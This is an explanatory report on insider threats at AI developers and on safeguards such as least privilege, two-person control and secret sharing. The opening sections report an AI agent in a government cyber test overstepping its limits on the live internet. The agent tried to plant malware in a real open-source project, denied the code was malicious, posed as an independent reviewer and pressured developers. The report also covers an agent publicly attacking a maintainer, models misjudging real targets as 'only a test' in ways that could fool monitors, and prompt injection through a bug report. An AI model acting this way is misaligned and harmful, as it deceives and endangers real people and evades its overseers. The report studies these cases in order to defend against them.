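A year later, an AI system pressured real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. It had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the 122 runs covered in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent (an AI system that works through a task on its own) acted on the live internet beyond the limits of the test.

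AISI counted 19 such actions. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic offers for cybersecurity work, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35. These rates may not be comparable, because AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026).

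The most serious series of actions began after one Mythos 5 agent failed to solve its task in the intended way. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the test network downloaded software from a real open-source project, whose developers had no connection with AISI. The agent planned to slip malicious code into the project and wait for the machine to install it.

According to The Hacker News, the agent kept trying for 34 hours. It offered the project a working bug fix with hidden malware. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code. Using a second account, the agent claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and it used the first account to post thanks for the independent check. It also contacted developers directly under invented names. The maintainer refused the code.

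AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that human vigilance had only narrowly stopped several of the attempts. The person who raised the alarm was not the one the agent was trying to persuade. That is a reason to let people outside a conversation see sensitive requests, because they are under less pressure to agree.

It is harder to say whether the agent treated its targets as real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's recorded reasoning, in which it judged it more likely that "GitHub", the website that hosts the project, "is genuinely real". Yet the agent apparently then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

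AISI tested this further in simulated copies of the original evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar problems, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and accepts "this is only a test" as an innocent explanation could therefore miss a real attack.

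Anthropic published its own analysis the same day in October. According to Constantin, it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intended. Anthropic also replayed the recorded run from a particular point, using Mythos 5 and three other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for the other models. The replays show how likely a model is to attack once it reaches that point, but not how often it would get there. The other models also started from work that Mythos 5 had done, which might have affected their behaviour.

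eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor.

AISI's test setup contributed to this behaviour. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the instructions were correct. The lack of filters is also realistic for the threats that matter most at an AI developer, because someone who stole a model's weights would run it without the company's filters.

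A milder case occurred outside testing. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. By his account, the agent then researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to write the post. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, and the operator had written the agent's general instructions. Shambaugh did not give in, but the post put pressure on someone whose approval the agent needed.

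No AI system is publicly known to have obtained real credentials by blackmail. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment was fictional and was meant to prevent a shutdown, not to obtain a login. The Mythos 5 agent used deception and social pressure but failed. Claude Code collected real logins for a criminal, but through technical attacks.

This absence is only moderately reassuring. People who give in to blackmail often keep quiet, and a victim might not know that an AI system wrote the threats. Developers can search their own records, but they find only the kinds of incident they think to look for. After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during other tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no further incident as serious. That search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed blackmail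 inside a company's own email.

### AI agents as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argue that AI models should count as insiders because they increasingly have authorised access and can take actions that cause harm. The US military's GenAI.mil service, for example, has more than 1.3 million users, and models also run on classified networks. In research settings, models have attempted sabotage, blackmail and the copying of their own weights. The researchers conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by staff.

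It acknowledges that models may not behave in deployment as they do in adversarial tests. It also criticises most government rules on insiders for referring to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency might therefore monitor its analysts carefully but have no equivalent programme for the AI agents working beside them.

The comparison is a good one for access controls, because an account that can copy model weights needs strict limits whether a person or a program uses it. Outsiders can also deceive an agent, much as they deceive a help-desk worker. Help Net Security describes a test by Elad Meged, of the security company Novee Security, on three vendors' own code repositories. A bot read a bug report from an outsider, ran commands from it and posted the output publicly. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text that an AI system reads as part of its work contains instructions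 for it to follow.

Several of the usual defences depend on facts about people, so "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. An agent has no debts, no relatives abroad and no career to protect. Checking its finances would be pointless, and neither the threat of prison nor a promise of confidential help would affect it as it would an employee. A new model also lacks the personal history that a background check depends on. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail.

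AI systems also differ from employees in that a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and a weakness in one copy is likely to be in all of them. Two employees who must both approve a sensitive action may have different loyalties and notice different things, but two copies of the same model could fall for the same trick. Copies might also help each other. In AISI's runs, one agent left account details and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. An AI developer that requires two people to approve access to its weights should therefore not accept approvals from two agents as a substitute.

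AI agents are in some ways easier for a developer to guard against than employees. Anthropic could replay the same moment many times to see how often Mythos 5 would attack, which nobody can do with an employee. A developer can also record everything an agent does at work without intruding on anyone's private life, but the record helps only if somebody reads it in time. AISI's agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July, but its security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It then shut down every run within an hour. A developer can cut off an agent at a much earlier sign of trouble than would justify suspending an employee, because suspension could damage an innocent person's career.

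## Insider cases at AI developers

Four cases since 2022 show in some detail what human insiders at AI developers have done, or allegedly done, with their access. Only one has led to a conviction.

### Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential designs for the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models.

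According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a former Google engineer copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, a special network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The material could have helped a rival build a machine for training models, but the rival would still have been far from having a trained model.

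Ding's motive seems to have been commercial. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing power.

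One of his lawyers told the jury that he had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence called the files personal notes that helped him remember his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

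Prosecutors indicated at the trial that Google noticed unusual activity and went to the authorities. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) points out that Ding used his normal login and approved tools such as cloud storage, and that such copying can go on for months without setting off an alarm. Google's door records were also misleading, because a door log can show only that someone used a card. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his identification card while he was in China promoting his company, so that he would appear to be in the office.

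In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding's talent-plan application, perhaps his clearest link to the Chinese state, came months after he had copied them.

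The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. This exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also cover Google's losses of more than $189,000 and pay a fine. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

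Ding's appeal was under way in October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### xAI's source code

Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He joined in February 2024, helped develop and train its model Grok, and had access to components across all the company's technology. Nearly everything known about what he did next comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which is one side's account.

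xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled, and that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. Three days later he resigned. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint doesn't establish a motive, but xAI argues that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

Li had just received about $7 million for some of his xAI shares, and the company says it arranged the second part of the sale to keep him. If the allegations are true, the money did not stop him, and it may have made leaving easier.

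xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The software had evidently recorded the transfer without blocking it. By then, 17 days had passed since the copying and ten since Li's last day at work, when he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company documents. He was due to start at OpenAI eight days later.

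xAI wrote to Li the same day to demand the files. The company says he then admitted, in a handwritten statement and in meetings with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files and concealed what he had done. He agreed to let investigators search his accounts. But according to xAI, he did not give them the current password for the most important account, which he had changed the day the letter arrived. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember it.

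xAI sued him on 28 August. Li's reply in court was mostly about procedure. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that the judge would issue a restraining order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. That is neither an admission nor a denial. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI then withdrew its offer, and he never started there, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a law firm.

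xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, allowed xAI to amend its claims, and dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In February she had written that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", a remark quoted in heise online's *No plausible claim*. Her rulings for OpenAI do not decide the separate suit against Li, and xAI's account of what he took remains an allegation.

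Beck Reed Riden point out that by keeping Li out of OpenAI, the restraining order also removed any basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. Proving use would have been hard anyway. The builders of a large model often can't explain where a particular ability came from, so a developer that suspects a rival of using its stolen code may never be able to prove it from the outside.

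### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. They had a contractor's login because one of them apparently worked for the contractor. That person had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems.

The group needed the model's online address as well as a login. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how they guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They knew the naming pattern from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Those hackers had got into Mercor through a widely used open-source tool. Anthropic therefore depended on the security of several organisations that it did not run. The group used the model where it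 was hosted, and there is no report that they copied its weights.

The group was reportedly more interested in playing with the model than in causing trouble, and asked for harmless things such as help building websites. Tom's Hardware says the group did this because harmless requests were less likely to attract Anthropic's attention. Both explanations could be true. If the group was trying to avoid attention, a monitoring system that looks only for dangerous requests would have missed it.

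No control is known to have caught the group. The case became public because someone with knowledge of it talked to Bloomberg, and Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating. In its statement, given in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company referred to "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor and said it had detected no breach beyond that vendor. It did not confirm that the group had used the model.

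### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, started working at OpenAI in July 2025. He denies stealing the company's secrets for Saudi Arabia and has pleaded not guilty to the one charge against him, so the claims about his conduct below are allegations. He could enter the company's San Francisco offices but was not authorized to use the executive conference room or attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

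Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in that room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. OpenAI determined that the device had been in place for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's computer held recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He had allegedly uploaded some to Dropbox, transcribed them with AI, and sorted and renamed them by date and content. At a hearing in November, a prosecutor said one device held 540 recordings, dozens of them of company meetings. If the prosecutors are right, the recording went on for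 weeks before anyone found the device behind the television.

The alleged motive is the most disputed part of the case. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, senior officials spoke of foreign threats and national security. Prosecutors opposing bail alleged that Alfozan was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government. They also wrote that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for his wife and son, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). They used these points to argue that he might flee, and they have not charged him with spying.

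In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Days later, one of them said in court that investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements. They can both be true, because an engineer may have trade secrets on a computer without having stolen them.

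Camera footage showed Alfozan near the conference room on several dates before staff found the device. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said it had identified the employee it believed responsible after examining the device, and had referred the matter to the FBI. Alfozan was arrested on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and doesn't concern model weights.

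On 19 October a judge refused to release Alfozan because he might not return for trial. According to Engadget, Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail if there was no evidence for a more serious charge. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and granted bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

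That may change. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's account, quotes prosecutors' objection that the defence seemed to assume "without support, that the government's investigation is complete". The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access held | Taken or attempted | Time before discovery | What revealed it | Position in late November 2026 |
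|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential designs for AI data centres | Over 2,000 pages | Nearly a year of uploads; he resigned about 19 months after the first | Google noticed unusual activity | Convicted of theft; appealing |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Components across the company's technology | Source code and other confidential files | 17 days | Routine review of transfer logs | Suit against OpenAI dismissed; claims against the engineer unproven |
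| Anthropic, 2026 (reported) | A contractor's permissions | Use of a restricted model | Less than a month | A source told Bloomberg | Anthropic confirmed an investigation in April |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | The offices, but not the conference room | Recordings of meetings | Two days for the device; perhaps weeks for the recordings | Staff found the device; cameras helped identify a suspect | Awaiting trial; pleaded not guilty |

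None of these cases clearly shows an outsider recruiting, deceiving or coercing an insider. Ding comes closest to having been recruited, because a Chinese company offered him a senior job. But he began copying files several months before the offer, and there was no evidence at the trial that the company had asked for them. xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged Li, pointing out that several engineers left at about the same time and that the same OpenAI recruiter had messaged them on an encrypted app. Judge Lin did not find that enough. A job offer from a rival can give an engineer a reason to take files even if the rival never asks for them.

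The contractor's worker seems to have belonged to the group that used Mythos, and so to have taken part willingly. In the OpenAI case, the alleged contacts with Saudi officials raise the possibility of recruitment, but prosecutors have not claimed that anyone directed the recording.

The public cases may leave out the kinds of insider compromise in which an outsider plays the largest part, so they don't show that AI developers have little to fear from the calls and threats that worked elsewhere. Three of these cases became well known through court proceedings against a named person who allegedly acted on purpose. If a caller tricks an honest employee into resetting a password, the company has no dishonest employee to take to court and may prefer to repair the damage quietly, although Clorox did sue its help-desk contractor. Blackmail victims also tend to keep quiet.

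The time before discovery ranged from days to many months, and it affected how much each company could do. xAI had a chance to act before Li reached his new job, and OpenAI found the device within days of its installation. Google's loss was harder to contain because Ding had had the files for months and was already pitching a company to investors.

No control is known to have stopped the first act in any of the four cases. File transfer records helped expose the copying at Google and xAI, but only after the files had left. At OpenAI, someone noticed an object in a room, and camera footage then linked it to a person. Cameras have an advantage over door records because a colleague can use someone else's badge but can't easily pass for them on video. At Anthropic, the only known warning came from outside the company. All the insiders had some legitimate access, so checks on who was logging in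 would have done little to stop them.

Four cases are too few to show how often this happens. Even if such cases arise independently at a steady rate and all become public, a count of four is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of about one to ten over the same period. If only a quarter become public, as the National Insider Threat Task Force's figure would suggest, four known cases would mean about 16 in all. But that figure concerns organisations in general, and nobody has shown that it fits AI developers.

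The count of four is incomplete. McConnell mentions an indictment over another insider scheme involving Google, and xAI accused a second former employee of copying source code before joining OpenAI. The rate of such cases is also unclear, because developers do not usually publish how many of their staff and contractors hold critical access. A rise in public cases could reflect more reporting rather than more theft, because the Justice Department is encouraging companies to report insider thefts.

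The known cases are those that left evidence, such as a log of a large transfer, a device behind a television or a source who talked. An engineer who photographs a screen or just remembers how a training method works leaves much less. Bulk copying of files therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all insider theft than of the known cases.

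## Safeguards that require several people and limit what one can take

In the four cases at AI developers, proven or alleged, the insiders could misuse their access without anyone else's agreement. An employer can't reliably tell in advance who will take a bribe, believe a caller or give in to a threat, but it can arrange its systems so that no single person can give away what matters most. If outsiders know this, staff are also safer, because there is little point in threatening someone who can't hand it over alone.

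A developer can limit what each person can access and how fast anyone can take it, and can require several people to approve the most sensitive actions. Nearly all staff are honest, and these safeguards slow them down, so the developer has to choose carefully what to protect this way.

### Less access for less time

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task needs. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, applies the idea to programs and machines as well as people. It sorts data by the harm that misuse could do. In its example, anyone in the company can read public data, groups with a business reason can read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data.

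Model weights are highly sensitive. Most researchers need to send a model prompts, read its replies and perhaps measure what happens inside it, but few tasks require copying the file. Barrett and colleagues recommend small tools that each do one thing, instead of a general server login that lets the user run almost any command. An AI developer could, for example, give researchers a tool that runs an experiment on the weights and returns the results, but has no command for copying them. Such tools also produce more useful records, because it is hard to tell what someone did from a log showing only that they opened a general session.

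Time limits reduce access further. Barrett and colleagues describe permissions that expire at the end of a shift, or that staff request when they need them. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advise customers to make login sessions expire at least once a day, which also limits how long a stolen session is useful. An engineer who can open the weights for four hours a week, instead of all 168, has that access about 2.4% of the time. The risk probably falls by less than the access time does, because an attacker with the engineer's login could wait for those hours or request more, though a request leaves a record and someone may question it.

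A system can also check the reason for a request. At Google, support staff who view a customer's payment details can link the access to a support case, and a program can then confirm that the details belong to the customer who filed the case. An AI developer could likewise check that a request for access to the weights matches a scheduled training run.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits have drawbacks. Engineers who can read most of a company's source code learn from it, fix bugs outside their own jobs and notice when a colleague writes something suspicious. Strict limits also can't protect the material a person needs for their work. If xAI's allegations are true, tighter limits might have reduced what Xuechen Li could copy, but someone who helps to train a model has to see much of how it works.

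### Two people for one action

Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. American rules for nuclear weapons are probably the best-documented example. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction the service has since replaced, requires commanders to mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability programme, and each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. It is a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. The guard who controls entry to the zone can't serve as the second person for someone inside,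 and two people with only interim certification can't form a team.

By this standard, a manager who approves a request without understanding it is not exercising two-person control. At an AI developer, the second person would need to know what a command does to the weights and have time to check it.

A system's physical design can enforce a two-person rule. The Titan II missile would launch only if two people turned their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Both members of a crew could still decide to act without orders. According to the Department of Defense, missile and submarine crews therefore also need a code that someone outside sends them after the President authorises a launch.

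Many other weapons carry a coded lock, called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code, so control depends much less on the guards. Before these locks, American inspectors at an allied airfield in Europe found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft started to leave without permission, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

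The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes another method, in which staff remove essential parts of a weapon and store them elsewhere until an order arrives. An AI developer could similarly encrypt backup copies of its weights and keep the key under separate control.

A coded lock protects little if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force used eight zeros as its launch code from 1962 to 1977. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. A 1973 manual did tell Minuteman crews to keep their eight code switches at zero under normal conditions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the zeros may have unlocked the missiles or may just have been the switches'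 resting position.

The two-person rule also does not extend to the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2020) examines how concentrated that authority should be. Requiring a second official's consent could stop a reckless order, but it could also delay a response when a President may have only minutes to decide. An AI developer has no comparable reason to exempt its chief executive, since nobody needs to copy model weights within minutes.

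### Splitting a secret

Some early combination locks on nuclear weapons had a four-digit code that two people could share, with each knowing half. This is a weak way to split a secret, because someone who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000. It also fails if either person is ill or forgets their half.

A quorum lets any *k* of *n* key holders act together, so access doesn't depend on two particular people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces the problem with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

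Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks. Three points determine a curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*², just as two points determine a straight line. To let any three of five people recover a secret, a computer sets *a* to the secret, picks *b* and *c* at random, and gives each person a different point on the curve.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the random numbers are 3 and 5, so that *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*². The calculation is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder:

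- *f*(1) = 7 + 3 + 5 = 15
- *f*(2) = 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves 16
- *f*(3) = 7 + 9 + 45 = 61, which leaves 10

The first three people receive 15, 16 and 10 as their shares. The fourth and fifth receive 14 and 11, by the same calculation.

To recover the secret, the first three people calculate 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work for any curve of this form, because the terms in *b* and *c* cancel in 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), leaving *a*. The multipliers depend only on which people take part, so they don't need to be secret. The third, fourth and fifth people would use 10, −15 and 6 to get 100 − 210 + 66 = −44, and adding 17 three times gives 7 again.

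Two people who combine their shares learn nothing about the secret. If the first two put together 15 and 16, they know that the secret is 45 − 48 + *y*, or *y* − 3, where *y* is the third person's share. But *y* could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. If *y* were 3, for example, the secret would be 0, and the curve 5*x* + 10*x*² would fit both of their shares. Because the computer picked *b* and *c* at random, all 17 possible secrets remain equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help.

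Anyone could guess a number between 0 and 16, so real systems replace 17 with a prime number many digits long. Shamir also points out that the computer can issue new shares for the same secret by picking a new *b* and *c*. An attacker who stole two shares last year and one this year could not then combine them. His scheme can also give some people more shares than others. A company president with three shares could act alone, which is convenient but gives an attacker a single person to threaten.

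Secret sharing has limits. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole secret, so someone who has tampered with it could keep a copy. The scheme protects only the key that decrypts the weights. Once a quorum has decrypted the weights and loaded them onto chips, someone with enough access to those machines might copy them without any share.

### How much a quorum reduces the risk

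Suppose an attacker has a 0.02 chance of compromising each of five key holders in a year, and that the five outcomes are independent. The number is invented, but it shows how much the rule matters. If any one holder can open the system, the chance that the attacker gets in is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096. If three must act together, it is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

The three terms are the chances of compromising exactly three, four and five holders. The quorum makes the attack more than 1,200 times less likely to succeed.

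It can also lock out the owner. If three of the five holders lose their shares, the other two can't recover the secret. The table assumes that each holder also has an independent 0.02 chance of losing their share during the year.

| Holders who must act together | Chance that an attacker gets in | Chance that the owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.096 | 0.000000003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0000008 |
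| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0038 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.096 |

In late 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, had to nullify an election because it could not decrypt the results. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his part (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*.

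According to heise online's *WTF*, the association is repeating the election and will require only two of the three parts in future. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the change reduces the chance of a lockout from about 5.9% to 0.12%. But two trustees could now collude to read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

All these calculations assume independence, but real key holders have a lot in common. If there is also a 0.005 chance that one event compromises three of the five holders together, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.00008 to about 0.0051, roughly 65 times as high. Nearly all the risk then comes from the shared event, so halving each holder's individual risk would only lower the total to about 0.0050, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to about 0.0026.

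A developer with a quorum should therefore worry most about what its key holders have in common. If one help desk can reset all their logins, a caller who fools that help desk may not need to fool any of the holders. Holders who report to the same manager may all obey the same improper order. The Northern Bank gang, for example, could plan its two kidnappings together. Holders in different cities, with different managers and different kinds of computer, are harder to compromise at the same time.

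### Keys that stay inside a device

A copied key works as well as the original, and its owner may never notice the theft. Companies therefore keep important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs or decrypts what staff send it without letting them read the key. An intruder can misuse the key only while they can reach the device, so the company can stop the misuse by cutting off their access.

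The device carries out any request that meets its rules, even if the person making it is dishonest. If a single administrator can tell it to decrypt the weights, that administrator doesn't need to steal the key. Keeping the key in hardware is therefore most useful with a quorum.

The root key of the internet's domain name system has both protections. The system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key. IANA, which looks after the system's root, uses the key in formal ceremonies. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, these usually take place four times a year, and at each one IANA typically signs a set of working keys for the next three months. Routine work can therefore continue without the quorum.

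Normal use of the root key needs credentials from three of seven cryptographic officers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two keys to open the safe deposit box that holds each officer's credentials, one held by the officer and the other by the ceremony administrator. It also bars the administrator from entering the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. An attacker who won over three officers would still have to get past the people who control the rooms and boxes.

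BTW Media warns that "ritual can imitate control". Solemn procedures and restricted rooms may make people confident even when one person has all the real power. A better test of control is whether those present can see what is happening and stop it. An AI developer could hold a similar ceremony to open a finished model's archived weights, which staff rarely need, but a quarterly ceremony would not work for weights that engineers use every day.

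### Approvals at Google and the NSA

Google's version, called multi-party authorization, requires a second person to approve a risky action before it goes ahead. Barrett and colleagues prefer approvals for a specific action to approvals for a broad level of access. Someone who approves the installation of one particular file knows what they have agreed to, unlike someone who approves an hour of unrestricted access to a server.

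The chapter also describes how a quorum can be undermined when every approver uses the same kind of centrally managed computer. An attacker who finds a way into one may be able to get into several and give all the approvals. Google considered the classic solution of giving staff separate computers for ordinary and sensitive work, but found that people wanted much the same features on both and that two sets were expensive and hard to maintain.

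In their chapter, Barrett and colleagues suggest three-factor authorization, in which the person making a very risky request confirms it on a well-protected phone. This helps if an intruder controls the company's computers, but it does nothing against a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request. A second person's approval protects against the dishonest employee, so Barrett and colleagues recommend using both. They explain their reasoning clearly but give no figures on how many attacks or mistakes these controls have stopped.

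There is more independent evidence about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working there as a system administrator, gave journalists many of its secret files. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the agency's response. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that an administrator like Snowden would now need another administrator present to access or move key information. The agency had locked the server rooms holding such data and required two people to enter them. But it had some 15,000 sites to change, which Alexander said would take time.

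The Pentagon's inspector general later examined seven of the agency's 40 new measures. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the agency had fully or partly implemented four of them, including two-person access. It had also reduced its number of system administrators. According to Federal Times, the inspector general still concluded that the programme had not fully achieved its aim of reducing insiders' ability to take data out.

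Federal Times also says that the agency had failed to reduce its number of privileged users, which seems to contradict FCW. Both could be right, because system administrators are only some of the people with special access. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler on another important group, the staff authorised to use removable media to move data in or out of the agency's systems. The agency had also not fully installed software to monitor its privileged users.

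The inspector general assessed whether the agency had made the changes, not whether they would have stopped Snowden, and published only a heavily redacted report. Still, AI developers have reason for caution, because an intelligence agency with a huge budget had not finished making the changes about three years after a very public failure.

### Slowing down the way out

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or a million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, sending it out would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

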